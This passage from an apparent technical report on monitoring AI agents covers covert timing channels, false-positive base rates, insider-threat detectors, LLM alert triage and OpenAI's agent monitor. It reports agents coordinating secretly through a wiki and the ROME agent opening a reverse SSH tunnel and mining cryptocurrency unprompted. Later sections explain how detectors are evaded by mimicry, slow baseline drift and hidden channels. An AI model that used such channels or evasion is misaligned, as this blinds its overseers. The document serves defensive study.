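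Agents can hide messages more easily in ordinary web traffic. OpenAI's agents also coordinated through a public German wiki, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026), and visiting a wiki is not suspicious in itself. Encryption usually prevents a network monitor from reading what an agent sends or receives, so the company would have to route the agent's traffic through a proxy that can read it. The proxy could then apply the package store's rule to the web and flag any job that submits text when it should only be fetching pages. It could still miss some messages, because an agent can also put information in the address of a page it requests.

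### The ROME tunnel

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how firewall alerts led researchers to a tunnel that an AI agent had opened without being asked. The researchers were training the agent, an Alibaba language model called ROME, with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model repeatedly attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

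The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across several runs with no clear pattern in their timing. The team then matched the firewall's timestamps to system and training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the calls that led to the network activity.

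In the instance the team called most striking, the agent opened and used a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. A reverse SSH tunnel is an outgoing encrypted connection through which someone outside can reach back in, so a firewall that only blocks incoming connections does not stop it. The agent also used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt asked for the tunnel or the mining, and the tasks did not require them.

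The reported alerts were for internal probing and mining-like traffic, and the paper does not say that the tunnel itself triggered one. The firewall may therefore have exposed the tunnel only indirectly, by prompting an investigation. A search for regular call-backs might have missed the violations, since their timing had no clear pattern. The team's sandbox software had its own controls on outgoing traffic, but the first warning came from a separate system run by the cloud provider. The firewall records alone had looked like a conventional break-in, and the team needed the tool-call logs to attribute the traffic to the agent.

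The team concluded that such behaviour can arise spontaneously during reinforcement learning, as a side effect of an agent's freedom to use tools. It judged current models "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability" and created training examples in which agents complete risky tasks safely. The evidence that the agent started the connections is good, because two independent sets of records match, but the explanation of why it did so is more tentative. It is also unclear from the account whether the tunnel outlasted the agent's task, so it may not have been covert persistence.

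### Timing channels

In a simple network timing channel, a sender either transmits a packet or stays silent in each fixed interval. The packets can contain nothing suspicious, but the gaps between them cluster around multiples of the interval. Cabuk, Brodley and Shields (2004), in *IP Covert Timing Channels*, built such a channel between two universities and tested two ways to detect it.

Their regularity test divides 2,000 packets into windows and calculates the standard deviation of the gaps, $\sigma_i$, in each window. It then measures how much these values differ from one another:

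$$\text{regularity} = \operatorname{STDEV}\left(\frac{|\sigma_i-\sigma_j|}{\sigma_i},\ i<j\right)$$

A low score suggests a timing channel, because ordinary traffic changes between busy and quiet periods while a fixed code does not. With windows of 100 packets, the average score was 4.6 for the channel and between 16 and 62 for ordinary traffic.

The similarity test sorts the gaps by length and counts how many neighbouring pairs are almost equal. For example, gaps of 40.0, 40.1, 40.2, 80.0 and 80.3 milliseconds form four neighbouring pairs, and in three of them the gaps differ by less than 0.5 per cent. At that limit, about 40 per cent of neighbouring pairs were similar in the timing channel, compared with 8 to 11 per cent in recordings of real web, file-transfer and remote-login traffic.

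The regularity test detected every example of the simple channel with no false positives, but failed when the sender varied the interval or mixed in ordinary traffic. The similarity test was more robust. With a cut-off 1.5 standard deviations from the average for ordinary traffic, it still caught every channel with a varying interval. When ordinary traffic made up a quarter of the packets, it missed 53 per cent of channels hidden in web traffic and 80 per cent of those in file transfers. It wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless flows, but only ten were tested for each protocol, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

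Gianvecchio and Wang (2007), in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, used entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If a share $p_i$ of the gaps falls into bin $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The bins for gap lengths were chosen so that ordinary traffic would fill them equally. A channel that changes the mix of gap lengths fills some bins more than others, which lowers the entropy. The test ignores the order of the gaps, so it can't detect a channel that reuses real gaps in a different order.

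For such channels they used conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable each gap is when the previous ones are known. Long patterns cause difficulty in a small sample, because a pattern that occurs only once looks perfectly predictable. Gianvecchio and Wang therefore added a correction:

$$\text{CCE}(m)=H(X_m\mid X_1,\ldots,X_{m-1})+u_m H(X_1)$$

Here $m$ is the pattern length and $u_m$ is the share of patterns of that length that occur only once. The score is the lowest value over all the lengths tried. With five bins it can't exceed about 2.32. Ordinary web traffic averaged 1.96, while the channel that reordered real gaps averaged 2.22. The channel stood out because its gaps had too little pattern, which is nearly the opposite of what the regularity test detects.

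The table gives the percentage of samples that each test detected, with cut-offs set to flag 1 per cent of harmless samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest difference between two distributions. Each channel provided 100 samples of 2,000 packets.

| Test | Simple channel with varying interval | Real gaps in a new order | Small delays added to keystrokes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 100 | 2 | 1 |
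| Regularity | 49 | 4 | 2 |
| Entropy | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Corrected conditional entropy | 100 | 100 | 4 |

The two entropy tests together caught all three channels, but using both could raise the false-positive rate to as much as 2 per cent. The regularity test did badly because the scores of ordinary traffic varied widely. The cut-offs were set to give a 1 per cent false-positive rate, so that figure does not show how many false alarms the tests would raise on another network. The printed cut-off for the entropy test on the keystroke channel must be a mistake, because it would flag scores of 21.20 or less, and harmless traffic averaged 19.42. The result is still plausible, since the channel averaged only 9.43.

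Even a perfect test that needs 2,000 packets can detect a covert channel too late to stop it leaking secrets. The channel built by Cabuk and colleagues sent about 1.85 characters a second with nearly 98 per cent accuracy. If half its intervals contained a packet, it would send 2,000 packets in about four minutes. In that time it could leak about 440 characters, enough for several passwords.

An analyst could apply the same tests to the times of an agent's tool calls or file reads, but neither study tried this. A run with a few hundred tool calls would give a much smaller sample than 2,000 packets, and the timing would depend on how long the model and its tools took to respond.

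### Limits on capacity

A channel's capacity is the most information it can reliably carry in a given time. Berk, Giani and Cybenko (2005) proposed detecting timing channels by how close a source's traffic comes to this maximum. Defenders can also try to reduce the maximum itself. If a channel sends $r$ yes-or-no signals a second and the receiver misreads a share $p$ of them at random, its capacity in bits per second is

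$$C=r\left[1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

With ten signals a second and 1 per cent errors, the capacity is 9.2 bits per second. Random delays that raise the error rate to 25 per cent reduce it to 1.9. At 45 per cent it is 0.07, which with ideal coding is still enough to send a 256-bit key in about an hour. The capacity reaches zero at 50 per cent, when the received signals have no relation to those sent. More random delay would slow the key further, but it would also slow legitimate traffic.

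To reduce the capacity to zero, defenders would have to ensure that nothing one job can observe depends on what another job does. This is difficult when programs share hardware, because one program's heavy use of memory can slow another down, and sharing disks, network cards and processors can have similar effects (Mantel and Sudbrock, 2007). Running the jobs on separate machines removes many of these channels but is expensive, and the jobs may still share a service.

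For example, even if none of the 1,000 jobs can write to the package store, one job's request may cause the store to cache a package, and another job may notice that the package now arrives faster. The access log contains only permitted reads. Giving each job its own copy of the packages would close this channel, but it would take more storage and leave jobs less free to install something new.

Security standards have therefore tended to limit the capacity of hidden channels instead of requiring its elimination. Cabuk and colleagues note that US criteria for trusted computer systems called for policies to keep these channels' bandwidth below a maximum. Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013) sought similar limits for DNS in *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*. Senders also lose capacity when they try to avoid detection. Gianvecchio and Wang expected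 that making their channels harder to detect would also make them slower, but left open whether such changes would be practical.

Limiting a hidden channel's capacity can protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but does little to protect keys. At one bit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years to send, while a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes.

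## False-positive rates and what they cost

Gianvecchio and Wang set their timing tests to flag 1 per cent of harmless samples. At that rate, a company that runs 10,000 agents a day would get about 100 false alerts daily. If one of those agents leaves covert persistence behind, fewer than one alert in 100 is real, and an analyst who has closed 60 false ones may close the real one too.

### One harmful run in 10,000

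Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used Bayes' theorem to calculate what share of a detector's alerts are real. Suppose a share $b$ of all runs is harmful (the base rate), and the detector has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$. Then a share $br$ of all runs is both harmful and flagged, and a share $(1-b)f$ is harmless but flagged anyway. Precision is the harmful part of everything flagged:

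$$\text{precision}=\frac{br}{br+(1-b)f}$$

With one harmful run in 10,000, 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, this gives

$$\frac{0.0001\times 0.9}{0.0001\times 0.9+0.9999\times 0.01}\approx 0.0089$$

or just under 0.9 per cent. Analysts would read about 111 false alerts for each harmful run they found, which would take more than 18 hours at ten minutes an alert. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 1.0 per cent, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 1.8 per cent. If recall stays at 90 per cent, the false-positive rate has to fall to about one in 10,000 before half the alerts are real.

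| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% |

The assumption of one harmful run a day may also be too high. If there were only one a month, the detector in the top row would have a precision of 0.03 per cent.

Analysts learn very little when this detector does not flag a run. Such a run is 99.999 per cent likely to be harmless, but a run picked at random is already 99.99 per cent likely to be harmless.

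Axelsson's example was a site with a few dozen workstations, which produced a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day left ten records each, so he treated every ten records as one event, giving 100,000 events a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for 66 per cent of its alarms to be real. At the same false-positive rate but 70 per cent recall, 58 per cent would be real. He compared this requirement with published tests and found that several detectors, including all the anomaly detectors, had false-positive rates ten to 1,000 times too high. Some signature detectors came close, but it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the tests.

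He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would lose all trust in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

### What counts as one case

A false-positive rate means little without its unit, such as a tool call or a whole run. Suppose each agent run contains 100 tool calls, and a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless calls, independently of one another. Then 63 per cent of harmless runs contain at least one false flag. In practice, calls in the same run are similar, so false flags probably cluster in fewer runs, but the rate per run would still be well above 1 per cent.

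Researchers have calculated false-positive rates per block of commands, per day of one person's activity, per person and per attack. A 1 per cent rate for one of these units can be compared with a 1 per cent rate for another only after both are converted into alerts per day.

### Recall within an alert budget

Accuracy is misleading when real cases are rare, so many researchers use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve instead. It shows recall at every false-positive rate from 0 to 100 per cent, and the area under it is called the AUC. Most of that area lies at false-positive rates too high for analysts to work with. If a team can handle ten false alerts a day from 10,000 runs, only the part of the curve at or below a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent matters.

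A detector with a higher AUC can find fewer harmful runs within a fixed budget of false alerts. In a hypothetical comparison, the first detector finds 60 per cent of harmful runs at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and finds the rest only slowly as the cut-off is relaxed. Its AUC is about 0.80. The second finds nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 1 per cent, then finds everything, for an AUC of 0.99. Within the budget of ten false alerts a day, the first finds 60 per cent of harmful runs and the second finds none.

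Recall within an alert budget is the share of real cases found by working through the alerts from the highest score to the lowest until the false ones use up the budget. The result depends on the size of the organisation. A budget of ten false alerts a day allows a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent with 10,000 runs a day, but only 0.01 per cent with 100,000.

Some detectors set their cut-off without limiting alerts to the number a team can read. *MambaITD* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, places the cut-off where it best separates the scores into two groups, so it adapts only to changes in the scores.

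### Strangers at the keyboard

Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, ran a widely used early comparison of anomaly detectors. They recorded 15,000 Unix commands from each of about 70 people, keeping only the command names for privacy. Fifty people served as targets. Each target's first 5,000 commands formed a baseline, and the researchers divided the other 10,000 into blocks of 100. They inserted blocks from the remaining 20 people to simulate a stranger taking over the keyboard. The inserted blocks made up 4.74 per cent of the data, and the people who built the detectors did not know where those blocks were.

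The six methods wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 6.7 per cent of harmless blocks and missed between 30.7 and 65.8 per cent of the inserted ones. Four had a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, but none met it. The method with the fewest false alarms looked for commands that the user had never typed before and that few other people used. It flagged 1.4 per cent of harmless blocks and caught 39.4 per cent of the inserted ones, giving a precision of about 58 per cent. If only one block in 10,000 had been inserted, its precision would have been about 0.3 per cent.

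More data on each intruder helped less than one might expect. With every method set to a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the better ones caught only 40 to 50 per cent of intruders after ten blocks, or 1,000 commands. False alarms also tended to come in long runs for the same person, probably because their work had changed.

The test was deliberately hard because the intruders were ordinary users doing ordinary work, so it is a reasonable comparison for an AI agent that uses another agent's credential and continues with similar tasks. In *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, Maxion and Townsend (2002) improved detection on the same data by 56 per cent, to about 61 per cent of inserted blocks, at a false-positive rate of 1.3 per cent. Their method compared how often the user typed each command with how often everyone else did.

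Maxion and Townsend also found a flaw in the test. Different targets had received different intruders, and 21 of the 50 had received none, so nobody could tell whether a miss was due to the intruder, the target or the method. For four of the methods, between 14 and 21 per cent of the hits came from recognising the same intruder repeatedly. They therefore ran a second test, in which they tested each person's detector on commands from all 49 others.

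### Real employees with planted threats

The ADAMS programme tested detectors on the records of about 5,500 real employees. One research team's system, PRODIGAL, scored each person's activity one day at a time. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) explains that a separate red team wrote scenarios based on known insider cases and added them to the records of suitable employees. The planted activity appeared in the records of about 0.2 per cent of employees and in 0.08 per cent of user-days.

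PRODIGAL reached an AUC of 0.979 on two months of data. Its 50 highest-ranked user-days were 65 times as likely as an average user-day to contain planted activity. At a base rate of 0.08 per cent, that is a precision of about 5 per cent, or two or three true positives among the 50. An analyst could work with such a list, but a reader who saw only the AUC would expect much higher precision.

Goldberg, Young and colleagues (2017), in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, extended the test to 16 months, with 54 planted instances of 28 scenarios. They combined the rankings of up to 40 detectors into one list without using knowledge of the scenarios. The combined list came within 5 per cent of the best single detector, which they could identify only afterwards. It also outperformed detectors they had designed for particular kinds of insider, such as saboteurs. This is encouraging for anyone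 who cannot predict how an agent will misbehave.

Goldberg and colleagues reported AUC for simplicity but doubted that it suited the task. An analyst does not need every malicious day near the top of the list, because one good lead per case may be enough to find the others. They also said they could not measure the actual false-positive rate, because nobody knew whether any of the real employees were misbehaving. If PRODIGAL had flagged a real thief, the test would have counted it as a false alarm.

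Each planted scenario lasted no more than a month, but CERT had found that about a third of known insider cases take longer than that to develop. An agent's hidden account could easily go unused for more than a month, and this test did not measure how well PRODIGAL would have detected such an account.

### Simulated companies

Few companies share records like these, so many researchers use CERT's artificial logs of employees' logins, files, email, web use and removable drives. In r4.2, a popular release, 70 of the 1,000 simulated employees are malicious, about 35 times the share in the ADAMS data. A detector that caught 90 per cent of malicious employees and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would have a precision of 87 per cent on r4.2, but only 15 per cent at the ADAMS base rate.

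Results on CERT data are also hard to compare. In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026) decline to compare their scores with those of another recent detector because it used a different release and a different unit. Their test covers 252 of the r4.2 employees over 501 days.

The researchers ran their main experiment on their own simulation of a company, with eight malicious insiders in each of ten runs. A basic system that combined rules and anomaly scores confirmed 33.7 false positives per run. Adding signals about people's intentions and communications raised this to 49.3. The researchers then added an "evidence gate", which confirms an alert only when several kinds of evidence support it. False positives fell to 0.2 per run, and to zero when the researchers also calibrated the email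 analysis on real Enron emails.

The F1 score for identifying malicious people rose at every step, from 0.57 to 0.77, 0.90 and 0.94, even though false positives increased from 33.7 to 49.3 at one of those steps. If the system had wrongly flagged 49 people when only eight were malicious, its F1 score could not have exceeded about 0.25. The false positives must therefore be alerts, many of them about the same people.

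The gate is a sensible idea, but there are two reasons not to expect the same improvement elsewhere. First, the detector uses signals about intent that come from the simulated employees' explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and a real company has no such record of its staff. Second, the gate takes longer to confirm a case because it requires a second kind of evidence, which an agent that creates one account and leaves it unused may never produce.

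### Detectors on companies' own logs

Two systems tested on large companies' real logs produced manageable numbers of alerts. One of them, *Beehive* (Yen, Oprea and colleagues, 2013), flagged 784 incidents in two weeks of logs from the technology company EMC, or 56 a day. EMC's existing security tools had caught only eight of them. About a quarter of the incidents were malicious or suspicious enough to need more investigation, and about two-fifths were breaches of company policy. Most of the rest came from automated software that nobody recognised. Beehive's precision was therefore 25 per cent, or 65 per cent if the security team also wanted to hear about policy breaches.

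*Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for detecting intruders who move from machine to machine inside a company. On 780 million logins at Dropbox over 15 months, the system detected 94.5 per cent of more than 300 attacks with fewer than nine alerts a day. One attack was a real red-team exercise, and the researchers simulated the others and added them to the logs.

Hopper probably raises few alerts largely because its target is narrow. It looks mainly for chains of logins in which someone switches to new credentials and reaches a machine that the original account could not use. This pattern covers an agent that picks up a leftover administrator key, but not one that adds a scheduled job to a server where it already works. Detecting the scheduled job would require a different detector, which would produce its own false alerts.

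### What analysts call a false alarm

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people and interviewed 21 who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations for attacks. In the survey, 14 said their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. One respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another found 50 in 200.

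The 99 per cent figure in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one analyst's estimate in an interview, not a measurement. Other interviewees distinguished two kinds of false positive: false alarms, in which the tool reports something that did not happen, and "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly reports what its rule describes but there is a legitimate reason for it. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99 per cent were benign triggers. One customer sold a type of folding table whose name resembled a database command, so every sale set off a database attack alarm. Another team investigated a flood of unfamiliar network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool.

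Most false positives about agents are likely to be benign triggers too. A rule that flags every account an agent creates can detect each one correctly and still waste analysts' time, because most of the accounts were part of the agent's job. Security teams can filter out these alerts with a list of approved changes, but not with more accurate statistics.

Commercial arrangements can also increase the number of alerts. Some interviewees at firms that monitor other companies' networks said that analysts there passed on doubtful alarms because they feared looking incompetent or incurring fines. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through senior contacts, and five of the seven centres in the interviews were in the UK, so the findings may not be typical.

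Too many false alarms can lead people to ignore a real one. In 2013, a newly installed tool at the US retailer Target detected the malware that was stealing customers' card details. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the company's operations centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. Staff had also turned off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files. Alahmadi and colleagues say teams commonly do this because they do not trust their tools enough to let them interrupt the business. A detector's recall is only an upper limit on what an organisation finds, because people may not act on a real alert.

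### Ten false positives a day

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, by Jérémy Canale, is built around an alert budget. Canale simulated a technology company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems, with 200 people, 343 laptops and other devices, 23 services and 166 servers. The simulation produces about 415,000 events a day across 35 kinds of logs. It includes 26 types of attack, such as insiders abusing emergency privileges and containers that start to behave unusually. Canale added harmless events that resemble attacks, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs.

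The table gives averages over ten simulated 36-hour periods, with the first 12 hours of each used only for learning. Recall is measured per attack. "Fusion" means adding up weak signals about the same entity, giving less weight to rules that fire often. "Tuned" systems also ignore rules that kept firing on the same entity during harmless activity.

| Detector | False positives a day at its own cut-off | Recall at that cut-off | Recall within ten false positives a day |
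|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Signatures of known attacks | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Isolation forest | 270 | 36% | 3% |
| Fusion | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Tuned rules | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Tuned fusion | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| Tuned fusion with linked entities | 19 | 71% | 71% |

Signatures had the highest recall at their own cut-off but were useless within the budget. Behaviour baselines did little better alone, though their signals were valuable when fused with others.

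The last row adds a graph that links people, devices, services and tasks that appear in the same events. Suspicion about one entity then raises the scores of its neighbours. To measure the effect of the links, Canale removed this spreading of suspicion and kept the signals and the budget the same. Recall fell from 81 to 62 per cent for attacks that left traces in several layers of the company's systems, but only from 66 to 63 per cent for attacks confined to one layer. An agent that uses a container to create an account on a shared service leaves traces in more than one layer, so linked records should help to find it. But in the final version of the system, analysts had to open 4.3 files for each attack detected, compared with 2.2 without links.

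Canale set these cut-offs knowing the correct answers, which no real team can do. With cut-offs fixed in advance on other simulated periods, the tuned fusion systems kept almost the same recall, but each exceeded ten false positives a day in two to four of the seven test periods.

The longer memory that helps to catch slow covert persistence also increased the false-positive rate. In one set of tests, lengthening the half-life of suspicion from one hour to 24 hours raised false positives from 9.7 to 120 a day.

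Growth reduced recall even when the detector did not change. When the number of people and the traffic both grew tenfold, one tuned system's recall within the budget fell from 62 to 32 per cent, because each attack had to compete with ten times as much harmless activity for the same few places in the budget. Computing power was not the constraint, since running any of these detectors cost less than $0.0003 per million events.

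New kinds of attack caused an even larger drop. Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types after tuning the rules. Tuned fusion with linked entities detected 97 per cent of the older types of attack and 30 per cent of the newer ones. The detection rate for tuned rules fell from 85 to 22 per cent. For agents, the lower figures are probably the better guide, because defenders have seen few real cases to base rules on.

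### Near-failure on real logs

On 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos, the baselines flagged 32,000 new pairings of users and machines a day, nearly all harmless. Even when allowed 100 false positives a day, Canale's systems raised only one alert that detected the red team. On real records from DARPA, the linked system detected all three labelled attacks within about two and a half minutes, but it raised 109 false positives a day. No system detected any of the three attacks when limited to ten false positives a day.

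The Los Alamos test did poorly partly because it used only one kind of log and had no tables to link entities, while the simulation had every log and every link between accounts and devices. Hopper shows that a detector can do much better on real logins when it looks for something more specific. Still, many companies' records of their agents are probably closer to the Los Alamos data than to the simulation's, especially where many agents share a credential.

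The simulated company also faced about 35 attacks a day on 200 people, which makes every system's precision look far better than it would be elsewhere. Canale's final system found 61 per cent of attacks with 5.8 false positives a day. At those rates, analysts at a company with one attack a month would read about 285 false alerts for each attack they found.

### Language models as the first reader

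One way to stay within a budget is to have a language model read the alerts first and close those it classifies as harmless. Canale tested this with two versions of Google's Gemini. The models cut false positives from 32.7 a day to about three, but they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that fusion had detected (31 to 44 per cent), removing those attacks from the analysts' queue. Precision rose from 57 to 88 per cent, while recall fell from 53 per cent to between 30 and 37 per cent. A company that measured only the precision of the remaining alerts would not notice the additional missed attacks.

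The models did not invent evidence. They accepted innocent explanations for real attacks, and an attacker who supplied such explanations could make this worse.

The final system sent alerts with a high risk score straight to analysts and let the model close others only when it reported at least 90 per cent confidence. Over three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4, which dismissed none of them while cutting false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. On three new periods, it dismissed four out of 23. Recall for attack types not used in tuning was only 17 per cent, mostly because the earlier stages had missed them.

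Canale also trained a small model to do this job and found that the choice of rewards mattered. With reinforcement learning, the model earned 1 point for closing a false alert and lost 1 for closing a real one. Sending a real alert to an analyst earned 0.5, and sending a false one earned nothing. If $p$ is the probability that an alert is real, closing it earns $(1-p)-p$ on average and sending it on earns $0.5p$. Closing therefore pays whenever

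$$1-2p>0.5p,\quad\text{that is, } p<0.4$$

In an ordinary company, perhaps one alert in 100 is real, so a model that applied this rule with no other information about the alerts would close all of them. In the tests, the model wrongly closed 36 per cent of real alerts about unfamiliar attack types before reinforcement learning and between 43 and 86 per cent afterwards. Canale could not confirm that the rewards caused this increase, but anyone training such a model should account for the real base rate when setting the penalty for a missed attack.

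False positives do more harm when software acts on them without human approval. In another simulated test, automatic responses contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes and left six alerts a day for people to review. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes but had to do 76 reviews a day. Two of the 16 automatic actions each day stopped harmless work. With an AI agent, such a mistake could revoke a credential that dozens of other agents are using.

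### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews each session after it ends, including the agent's tool calls and reasoning. It sends a session to human reviewers if the agent's behaviour seems to conflict with what the user wanted or with company rules. This is too late to stop an agent from using a stolen key, but reviewers could still remove a hidden account or scheduled job.

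*OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of interactions. At that scale, even a very low false-positive rate creates a lot of work. A rate of one in 100,000 would produce 200 false alerts from 20 million harmless interactions.

The monitor's alert count includes both real misbehaviour and mistakes, so it is not a false-positive rate. To calculate that rate, OpenAI would need to divide the number of alerts its reviewers dismissed as harmless by the total number of harmless interactions. Reviewers would also have to agree on which alerts to dismiss. If an agent gets round a restriction to finish its task, as OpenAI's agents sometimes did, one reviewer might count it as misbehaviour and another might dismiss it as harmless.

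Recall is even harder to estimate from alert counts. A small number of serious alerts could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses most of their misbehavior. OpenAI said the monitor had caught everything that employees reported independently, but employees can report only what they notice. A better test would be to plant hidden accounts and scheduled jobs in a sample of sessions, much as the ADAMS red team planted its scenarios.

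## How detection is evaded and what limits evasion

Evasion means misbehaving in a way that a detector does not flag. Researchers measure it by how far recall falls at a fixed false-positive rate. Planting hidden accounts in a sample of agent sessions measures how often a monitor catches agents that make no effort to hide, but agents that avoid what the monitor looks for are harder to catch.

Disguising malicious code can greatly reduce the detection rate. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) covers detectors of malicious software packages, which an agent could leave in a shared package store. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the best detector caught 95 per cent of ordinary malicious packages but only 24 per cent of those the researchers had disguised. Training it on disguised examples made it significantly more robust to disguise without harming its performance on ordinary packages.

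An agent can evade detection by resembling normal behaviour, gradually shifting the baseline, spreading its activity over time or identities, or corrupting the records. A defence against one method may not work against the others.

### Resembling normal behaviour

In a mimicry attack, harmful activity is made to look like behavior the detector accepts as normal. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested one against pH, a detector that learned which short sequences of requests a program normally makes to its operating system. pH flagged the original attack on a file server. The modified attack contained no unfamiliar sequences, so pH would have missed it even at the strictest alarm threshold. The test covered one attack, one program and one detector, and the researchers checked the sequence against the learned data without running it on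 a protected machine. They concluded that the risk existed but could not yet say how serious it was.

pH considered the order of requests and ignored their contents, so opening a harmless file looked the same as opening the password file. Wagner and Soto recommended checking the contents too, recording which requests fail, and keeping the baseline as small and precise as possible. The same advice applies to an agent's shell commands.

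Later detectors analyse graphs of system events, which link each program to the files and network connections it used. In *Sometimes You Aren't What You Do*, Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) still evaded a selection of these detectors every time on public datasets, without changing what the attacks did.

*ProvAgent* (2026) describes a detector that held up better. It learns how each program normally behaves, so borrowed activity that doesn't suit a program makes that program look more suspicious. Its detection stayed stable when the researchers altered one dataset using code released by Goyal and colleagues. But on the unaltered data, its first stage had flagged only 19 of the 72 entities involved in attacks, along with 1,941 harmless ones, so it had little recall to lose. The released code was also older than the detector, and an attack designed against the detector might do better. Sang,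 Zhou and colleagues (2025) present another detector meant to resist this kind of evasion in *MirGuard*, and write that no earlier approach had fully dealt with the problem.

A poor detector can look robust because it flags nearly everything, so a robustness figure means little without the false-positive rate. *Are We There Yet?* (2025) reports that a very small change to the Los Alamos records hid every attack event from a graph-based detector, while evasion succeeded much less often on other data. According to the paper, the detectors could barely tell attacks from normal events in that other data, which lowered their alarm thresholds and made evasion harder.

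Some detectors still catch attacks that have been slightly altered. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports a test on records of network connections, with fixed limits on how far an attacker could alter each record. For two detectors built from decision trees, the researchers proved that no permitted change could hide more than about 1 per cent of the attacks. A neural network caught only 7 to 32 per cent of the altered attacks, depending on the training run. The tree-based detectors may have relied on features outside the attacker's control, such as the other machine's replies, but the researchers did not verify this. If so, a cloud provider's own record of a new key is safer evidence than the agent's description of what it did. Resisting small changes to known attacks is still different from recognising new ones.

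### Few tests on insiders

Most of these results concern outside attackers. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies that used CERT's simulated company logs. It examined which dataset versions, features, methods and measures the studies used, but none of its four questions was about evasion. Robustness tests on insider data from 2025 and 2026 are scarce.

In *Obfuscation of Malicious Behaviors for Thwarting Masquerade Detection Systems*, Maestre Vidal and Sotelo Monge (2020) used the file activity of 20 real Windows users and found that two simple disguises worked against well-known classifiers. They expected detection to get worse as an intruder observed more of the user's legitimate activity. An AI agent that takes over a colleague's task may start with a full record of the colleague's activity in its files.

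The closest recent test, reported by Ferrel (2026) in *HBEE*, simulated a company of 100 employees, all played by a language model. One employee was secretly trying to remove data, and in some runs it also had instructions to be cautious and unremarkable. Ferrel predicted in advance that the insider would attract more suspicion than an innocent colleague. Instead, no colleagues suspected the median insider, while two suspected the median innocent employee.

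This does not show that caution caused the difference. Half of the 40 insiders in the comparison had no instructions to be cautious, and the innocent employees came from separate runs with no insider. The simulated behaviour analytics did not help either, because they ranked the median insider without such instructions 51st out of 100, which is what chance would produce. Ferrel concluded that caution did not shift the insider's rank, but the margins of error were wide enough to allow a shift of ten places or more in either direction.

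The simulated employees also communicated much more evenly than real employees do, and Ferrel does not claim the result would hold in a real company. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on colleagues' suspicion or other agents' reports as a substitute for logs.

### Moving the baseline

A baseline that updates itself can learn to accept misuse. The exponentially weighted average described earlier moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new value. If the detector flags any value more than $k$ above the average and leaves flagged values out of the update, then the most that one unflagged value can raise the average is

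$$m_t-m_{t-1}=\alpha(x_t-m_{t-1})\leq\alpha k$$

Suppose an account averages 20 outbound connections a day, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $k=10$. The average can rise by at most one connection a day, but this bound doesn't limit the total rise. After 20 days the average could reach 40, and the detector would then accept a day with 50 connections, which it would have flagged at the start.

The defender can limit the total drift by keeping the original average, $m_0=20$, as a fixed reference and raising an alert if the current average moves more than 5 away from it. However patient the agent is, it can never make more than 35 connections in a day without an alert. Legitimate changes will also trigger this alert, so a person has to decide when to replace the reference.

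A cumulative-sum test can catch the drift sooner. It adds up each day's excess over the reference after subtracting a small allowance $d$:

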